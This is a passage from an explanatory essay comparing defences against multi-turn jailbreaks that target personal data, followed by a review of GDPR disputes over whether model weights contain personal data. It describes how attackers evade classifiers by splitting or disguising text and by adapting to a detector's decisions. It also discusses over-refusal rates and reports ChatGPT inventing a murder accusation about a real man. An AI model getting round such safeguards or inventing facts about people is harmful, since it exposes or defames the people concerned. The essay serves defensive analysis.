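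The measured rise in over-refusal was small. On XSTest, a set of safe questions with alarming words in them, such as how to kill a computer process, refusals rose by 2.8 percentage points on both models, to 12.4% and 18.8%. But XSTest consists of single questions, so it can't measure the effect of the rule that the model refuses the rest of a conversation once the defence is triggered. Under this rule, a user who triggers the defence by accident at the second turn has to start again. Dropping the rule raised the success rate of attacks on Llama from 1.6% to 5.2%, which might be acceptable for an ordinary chatbot.

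THRD is also slow. On one consumer graphics card, it added about 15 seconds per turn on Qwen and 22 on Llama, which is longer than most people would wait for each reply.

A more serious problem for personal data is that THRD checks a reply only after the user has received it, and uses the result at the next turn. Ma and colleagues argue that one partly helpful reply rarely completes an attack. That may be true of instructions for making a weapon, but a single reply containing someone's home address is enough to cause harm. *Conf-Guard* uses a better measure for personal data, counting an attack as successful as soon as the user receives one jailbroken reply.

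### Checking the reply before the user gets it

Shen and colleagues' classifier, TurnGate, does check replies first. It is a small language model with four billion weights. It receives the conversation so far, the new message and the chatbot's proposed reply, and then passes or blocks the reply. The aim is to block at the first turn where the reply would give the user enough information to do harm:

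$$t^*=\min\{t:\mathrm{Suff}(x_t,g)=1\}$$

Here *x* is everything up to and including the proposed reply, *g* is the harmful goal, and Suff equals 1 if a capable person could now achieve that goal. Training rewarded TurnGate for blocking at exactly that turn and penalised it for blocking too early, too late or in a harmless conversation. The researchers generated 8,000 harmful conversations and 8,000 harmless ones on similar technical subjects, and held some back for testing.

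| Classifier | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with the history and proposed reply | 78.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2, with the user's messages only | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| TurnGate | 17.7% | 16.6% |

Llama Guard, Meta's widely used safety classifier, missed almost every attack even though it received the conversation history and the reply. Giving a classifier the whole conversation therefore isn't enough without training for this kind of attack. GPT-5.2 missed more attacks when it had the replies than when it had only the user's messages, although it also blocked half as many harmless conversations. Shen and colleagues' main argument is that seeing the reply helps, but the comparison doesn't isolate that benefit. Training probably explains much of TurnGate's advantage, since the same small model missed 70.8% of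 harmful conversations before training.

TurnGate did much worse against an attacker who could adapt to its decisions. The attacker succeeded on 26% of requests with the fewest rounds allowed, and on just under 68% with five times as many. TurnGate makes attacks take more effort but doesn't stop someone who keeps trying. Shen and colleagues report that it adds negligible delay.

TurnGate's training data covered only chemistry and cybersecurity. It missed 50.3% of the harmful cybersecurity conversations when trained on chemistry alone, compared with 20.8% when trained on cybersecurity. There is little reason to expect it to work well on privacy requests without new training data.

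*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, built at the security company Zscaler, that needs less computation to check long chats. It turns each message into a short numerical summary, then looks for patterns across the summaries. On 14,038 conversations it scored 0.94 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.07 lower and had twice the false-positive rate. This is a good result on a fixed set of conversations, but TurnGate's results suggest that an adaptive attacker would evade the detector more often.

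### A classifier for a commercial chatbot

The system with the lowest overhead comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that guard Claude against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous version used one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's answer. Attackers could get past it by splitting or disguising text so that neither part looked harmful on its own. The new version scores the answer in the context of the conversation as the model writes it.

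Scoring everything this way with one classifier cost 50% more than the previous system, so the researchers split the job into two stages. A probe first scores Claude's internal activity, which costs almost nothing because Claude has to compute that activity anyway. If the score is high, a larger classifier examines the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

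In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal and used 3.5% as much compute as the previous system.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the new system and found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous system. At the earlier rate they would have found three or four, so luck could account for part of the improvement. No tester found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

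| Defence | Result against attacks | Harmless requests refused | Computing cost | Requests tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THRD | Success fell from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0% | 12.4% and 18.8% on the two models, up 2.8 points | 15 to 22 seconds per turn | General harms |
| TurnGate | Success of 26%, rising to almost 68% with more attempts | 16.6% | One extra small model, negligible delay | Chemistry and cybersecurity |
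| Constitutional Classifiers++ | One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | At most 0.05% of ordinary traffic | 3.5% of the previous system's | Weapons |

The refusal rates aren't comparable because the first two come from harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, while Anthropic measured ordinary traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons.

None of these tests includes results for privacy requests. I expect those requests to be harder to classify. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, but a phone number may belong to a restaurant or to a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband. The classifier would need to know whose number it is and why the user wants it, and the conversation may not contain either fact.

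### How many refusals are mistakes?

A small rate of wrong refusals can affect a lot of people. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are attacks, and a classifier catches 82 of them. If it also blocks 1% of the harmless conversations, that is about 10,000 conversations, and more than 99% of its refusals are mistakes. If it blocks only 0.05% of them, that is about 500, or roughly six for every attack it catches.

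Refusing more often doesn't guarantee better protection. Ma and colleagues tested SAGE, an older defence that judges each turn separately. With SAGE, Llama-3-8B refused 99.6% of the safe XSTest questions, yet the X-Teaming attack still succeeded on 17.5% of harmful requests from one test set.

Defences that block requests for personal data would sometimes wrongly refuse patients who want their surgery's phone number, reporters looking for a press office and people asking about themselves. A developer could prevent most disclosures by refusing all such requests, but the chatbot would then withhold even contact details that are meant to be public.

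### Filters that look for personal data in the answer

An output filter checks each reply for personal data before the user receives it, and removes any it finds or blocks the reply. Simple filters look for patterns, such as an @ sign between two strings of letters. Others use a model that recognises names and postal addresses.

A filter on the model's output can work regardless of how the attacker got the data out, or whether it came from the weights, a web page or someone's inbox. In the 2023 experiment, a simple pattern-matching filter run by OpenAI could have removed the email addresses from ChatGPT's replies, including false ones that might belong to somebody else. But it would also remove a customer service address, or an address in a letter the user asked the chatbot to edit.

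A filter can't catch a fact that replies imply but never state. In the earlier example, a company chatbot helps colleagues book a trip for an employee on dialysis. A filter that blocks email addresses and the word "dialysis" would miss replies that only imply the employee's condition.

| What the assistant's reply contains | Filter's decision | Chance that he is on dialysis, given the replies so far |
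|---|---|---|
| His private email address | Block | 0.1% |
| His only free mornings are Tuesday and Thursday | Pass | 4.8% |
| He can't be away for more than two nights | Pass | 33% |
| He needs a low-potassium meal | Pass | 98% |

The filter works on the first reply but fails on the others. A program that kept a running estimate of how much the replies reveal could block the fourth, but it would need to know how strongly each answer suggests dialysis, and the numbers in this example are invented. Blocking the reply would also prevent the colleague from ordering the meal, and the colleague might take the refusal as a hint. It would be better for the employee to send his meal request straight to the airline, so that the assistant never has it.

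### Limits on what the assistant can open

Access limits apply to all of an assistant's records. Before the assistant receives a file, ordinary software checks whether the user and the task require it. If not, the software withholds the file, so no jailbreak can extract it from the conversation.

Removing the protected items before the assistant received them would have prevented many of the leaks in the hospital and job interview tests by Das and colleagues. The items were labelled, so software could have filtered them out. To schedule a job interview, the assistant only needs to know that the candidate is busy from two to three o'clock, not whom the candidate is meeting.

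Telling a model to protect privacy is a much weaker defence than withholding private files from it, as Wang and colleagues' test of GPT-4o showed. Prompts can get a model to ignore the instruction, but they can't make it reveal a file it doesn't have.

Access limits don't protect data stored in the model's weights, and a company that blocks data brokers' sites from its chatbot's search results will still miss many other pages. Somebody also has to set the permissions correctly. Some tasks need sensitive records, since an assistant can't summarise a patient's history without reading it. The company can then restrict what else the assistant does while it has access. For example, an assistant with an inbox open shouldn't be able to follow links from a stranger's email without asking the user. These limits mean more work for the company and more interruptions for the user, but I would put them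 first for protecting private records.

### What individuals can do

Li and colleagues advised people not to put anything online that they wouldn't want to share with everyone. They recommended setting the privacy controls on social platforms properly for information meant for a particular group, and suggested using different names on different platforms to avoid identification.

The first two suggestions still work for new information that people control, but much of what is online about a person comes from employers, relatives, public records and data brokers. Using different names helps less than it did in 2023, because models with web search can now identify some people from what they write. Anyone who wants to stay anonymous also has to be careful about mentioning a job, a home town or an unusual hobby.

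For data that is already public, the most useful step is to take down the page or ask the site or data broker to remove it. A chatbot that searches the web will then find less, although copies may remain elsewhere. Removal won't change a model that has already trained on the page. Only the developer can retrain the model or filter its answers, and the law determines whether a person can compel the developer to do so.

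People can sometimes make leaked information gradually useless by changing their phone number or email address, so that the model's weights hold only the old one. That doesn't work for a date of birth or a medical diagnosis.

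## What does privacy law make of data that can be extracted from a model?

A person who wants a developer to remove their phone number from a model has a stronger case if the law treats the model as containing personal data. It is generally accepted that privacy law covers the web pages a developer collects for training and a chatbot's reply that gives out someone's address, but whether it also covers the model's weights is disputed. Extraction experiments are the main evidence in that dispute.

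In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data.

### The European test

In September 2024 Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data still contains any. The EDPB replied that December, in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), that it depends on the model.

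Under the Board's test, a model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident. Each likelihood must be "insignificant for any data subject", given all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use. The assessment takes account of cost, time and available technology. A public chatbot may therefore fail a test that a model open only to a company's employees would pass.

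The developer has to supply the evidence. If its documents don't show that it took effective measures, the authority can find that it has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. Passing a test against known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks, so a developer that has tested only single-message jailbreaks has little evidence that its model resists multi-turn ones.

### A jailbreak that works only for famous people

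To see roughly how the Board's test would apply, suppose a published jailbreak gets a chatbot without web search to give correct home addresses for 30 of 50 well-known actors but for none of 1,000 people with no public profile.

1. A home address linked to a name is personal data. Actors have rights under the GDPR like anyone else, although their fame may affect what use of their data is lawful.
2. Nobody can work out an actor's street from their name, so the 30 correct answers almost certainly came from the training data.
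3. Anyone can paste in a published jailbreak at almost no cost, so it is a means that people are reasonably likely to use.
4. The likelihood of disclosure is clearly not insignificant for those 30 actors. The test refers to *any* data subject, so the model is not anonymous.

The 1,000 failures don't change this conclusion. They don't show that the other people are safe either, because the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. If the training data covered 100 million such people, that rate would mean 300,000 disclosures. The developer would need about 30,000 failures in a row to lower the upper limit to one in 10,000, and that would still be a limit on the average risk, not on each person's. The Board doesn't give a number for "insignificant".

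Blocking the jailbreak wouldn't be enough to resolve the legal question. The Board notes that limiting a model's outputs may do nothing to stop someone with direct access from extracting the data, and its test covers extraction both through outputs and through direct access.

Deciding whether a general chatbot's model is anonymous may not require a jailbreak. The Board says a model can't be anonymous if it is designed to reply with personal data from its training when someone asks about a specific person. VISCHER (2024), a Swiss law firm, points out that ChatGPT will name the head of Switzerland's data protection authority if asked who holds the post. Jailbreak experiments are more useful for finding out which people are exposed, and how badly.

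### The argument that weights contain no personal data

Five months before the Board's opinion, a German regional authority, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, reached the opposite conclusion in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). Its argument starts with how a model processes text. The model splits a name such as Mia Müller into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training adjusts how strongly it associates such fragments. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because each can point to a particular person. But in the Commissioner's view, a tendency for "ller" to follow "Mü" is a fact about the German language, not about Mia Müller. Denmark's data protection authority had made a similar argument in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

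This is convincing for fragments of a common surname but not for a phone number. A model that gives the right ten digits after someone's full name contains information about that person, however widely it is spread across the weights. The Board says information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. The authority in Baden-Württemberg, another German state, also accepts that numbers in an AI system may identify someone, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

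The Commissioner rejects a comparison with encryption because no key can restore the whole training set from the weights. That is true, but a data subject's privacy is compromised as soon as the model outputs their phone number.

The Commissioner's better argument is about the effort extraction takes. Under the Court's case law, a way of identifying someone doesn't count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate time, cost and labour. Extraction attacks require expertise, and confirming that a model memorised its answer requires the training data. Researchers spent $200 recovering training text from ChatGPT, but the Commissioner objects that this figure covers only the queries, not their time, their skill or the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text.

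That fairly describes a scientific experiment, but an attacker has an easier job. Someone who wants a phone number can check it by calling it, and doesn't care where the model learned it. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT used a role-play prompt that the researchers had copied from Reddit.

The Commissioner adds that deliberately overcoming a model's safeguards might be a crime in Germany, in which case it might not count as a reasonable means. That argument wouldn't cover disclosures that need no jailbreak, such as any address that ChatGPT gives in answer to a plain question.

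VISCHER takes a position between the two. It treats the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model contains personal data depends on whether an application's users are reasonably likely to enter a prompt that extracts it. The same model could then contain personal data in a public chatbot but not in a tool that only sorts invoices. This is close to the Board's distinction between public and internal models, although the Board also wants authorities to consider unintended reuse or disclosure of the model.

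The evidence favors the Board's position, and national authorities are supposed to take the utmost account of its opinion. But the opinion is guidance, not a court ruling, and the Hamburg paper notes that the Court of Justice had not yet decided the question. Germany's federal commissioner (BfDI) was still collecting views on it in the summer of 2025 through its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025).

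### Rights that are hard to apply to weights

| GDPR rule | What it requires | Why it is hard to apply to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | The developer needs a legal ground for using the data | It can't realistically ask everyone on the web for consent |
| Access | People can ask what data an organisation holds about them | The developer can search its training files but can't list everything the weights could produce |
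| Correction | People can have false data put right | No single weight holds the fact, and further training can change other answers |
| Erasure | People can have data deleted in certain cases | The fact may survive unlearning, and retraining is very expensive |

Developers without consent usually rely on "legitimate interests". A developer must name a lawful and specific interest, show that pursuing it requires the data, and show that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. The Board tells authorities to consider what those people could reasonably expect, including where the data came from and whether they know it is online. Those expectations differ between a professor who publishes an office address and someone whose phone number appears in a leaked email.

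The Board also suggests voluntary measures that could tip the balance in the developer's favour. A developer could wait between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to object. It could also let people report that a model has repeated their data and explain how to reproduce the leak, so that engineers can try to make the model unlearn it. But people must discover a leak before they can report it. Most won't try to jailbreak a chatbot to find their own address, and a failed attempt would be weak evidence that the model can't reveal it.

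If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority can fine the developer or order it to delete some of the data. If partial deletion isn't possible, the authority can order the deletion of the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. The Hamburg Commissioner agrees that training must be lawful, but says that unlawful training doesn't make it unlawful for another business to use the finished model. In the Commissioner's view, people can still demand access, correction and erasure, but only for a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

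### When the details are false

A chatbot can also break the GDPR by inventing facts about a person. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. None of that was true, but ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*.

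noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy group, complained for him to Norway's authority that March. The complaint relies on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, so nobody has to prove that the model memorised anything. The group wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model. It also argues that a warning about possible mistakes can't replace the legal duty, as reported in heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

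The dispute about weights matters less here because, even under the Hamburg view, Holmen could demand correction of what the chatbot tells people about him. Correction is difficult in practice because a developer can block one false answer, but a differently worded question may then produce another.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions* reports that noyb published a screenshot but not the whole conversation, in which Holmen had earlier asked about his brother. The Decoder couldn't reproduce the accusation with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. The screenshot is good evidence that ChatGPT made the accusation once, but it doesn't show how likely other people were to receive it.

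The complaint has since moved to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing. An earlier complaint against OpenAI took almost as long to settle. The complainant filed it with the Dutch authority in October 2023, it reached the Irish authority the following April, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) recorded an amicable settlement in May 2025.

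### The Italian case

Italy acted much faster at first. On March 20, 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT became unavailable there. The Garante suspended the ban on April 11 and ordered OpenAI to make changes, including a public information campaign.

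The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It found that OpenAI had not reported the March leak, had begun training without first identifying a legal basis, had told people too little about its use of their data, and had no system for checking users' ages. It also found that OpenAI had not properly run the campaign ordered in 2023, and ordered a new one lasting six months.

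On March 18, 2026, a Rome court annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken any of these rules (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). It held that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment takes the lead on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so the Garante could open proceedings in January 2024. But Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its European establishment that February, and the court ruled that the Garante should then have handed the file to the Irish authority.

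The Garante had argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended, and had sent Ireland only the continuing ones. The court rejected this argument because a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board says that pending cases move to the new lead authority. The opinion deals "mainly" with continuing infringements, and the judge took "mainly" to mean that it also covers those that have ended.

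ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects Ireland to take up the allegations. However, *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, argues that Ireland's power comes from OpenAI's establishment there, so Ireland may have none over conduct that ended before the establishment existed. In that case, no authority could act on what OpenAI did around ChatGPT's launch. The court didn't explain how Ireland would acquire power over that earlier conduct, so the worry is reasonable, but it will remain untested unless Ireland declines to act or OpenAI challenges its power to do so.

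The case therefore produced no ruling on whether training ChatGPT was lawful or whether its weights contain personal data. Canadian regulators, however, found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected users' personal data without valid consent from the outset, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*.

### California's answer and Europe's proposed change

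California's legislature has largely settled the question that divides European authorities. A 2024 amendment to the California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since January 2025, states that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it.

But the Californian rights are narrower. The Act gives people the right to see, correct and delete the data that larger businesses hold about them, but it doesn't require businesses to have a lawful basis before they collect data. The right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request, which fits a user's chats much better than an address taken from someone else's website. The Act also excludes most information that is lawfully public, so it would probably do little for the professors in the 2023 experiment, who had put their contact details online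 themselves.

The European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would count as personal for an organisation only if that organisation could itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. The proposal builds on a Court of Justice ruling from September 2025, which held that data with the names replaced by codes can be personal for one organisation and not for another.

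The Board's test for models counts what "another person" could do, so the change could weaken it. A business that runs a chatbot on someone else's model might argue that the weights contain no personal data as far as it is concerned, even if a skilled attacker could extract some. A developer that employs people to attack its own models would find this harder to argue. The package would also confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests for AI training. In February 2026 the Board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged legislators not to adopt the new definition.

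### Who answers for a leak

Several parties can be responsible for the same leak. An attacker who collects people's addresses with a jailbreak usually becomes a controller and needs a lawful basis. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, but that exemption wouldn't normally cover someone who publishes or sells the addresses. A data subject may never find out who the attacker was.

After hackers stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate, and it can't avoid paying compensation merely because a third party caused the harm. If courts apply the same reasoning to chatbots, a company that ignored a well-known jailbreak would be in a much weaker legal position than one whose safeguards failed against a new one.

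The developer is the obvious party to hold responsible for data in the weights, since it chose the training data and is the only one that can retrain a closed model. The Board also expects a business that deploys the model to check appropriately whether the developer trained it unlawfully, and the business can't ignore a finding by a court or an authority that it did. The Hamburg Commissioner believes that weights contain no personal data, but still says businesses that run a model themselves should use the developer's safeguards and add their own, such as filters.

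Responsibility shifts to the business when the data comes from its own records. If a hospital connects a chatbot to patient files and a stranger gets it to reveal a diagnosis, the hospital is responsible because it gave the chatbot access. Buying the system from a supplier wouldn't excuse it. Matheson's *World Data Protection Day 2026* (2026) describes a similar case without AI, in which an authority fined a fast-food business after a contractor's badly configured server exposed employees' passport numbers. The hospital would normally have to report the leak to its authority within 72 hours, and might be able to recover some of the cost from the supplier if it was also at fault.
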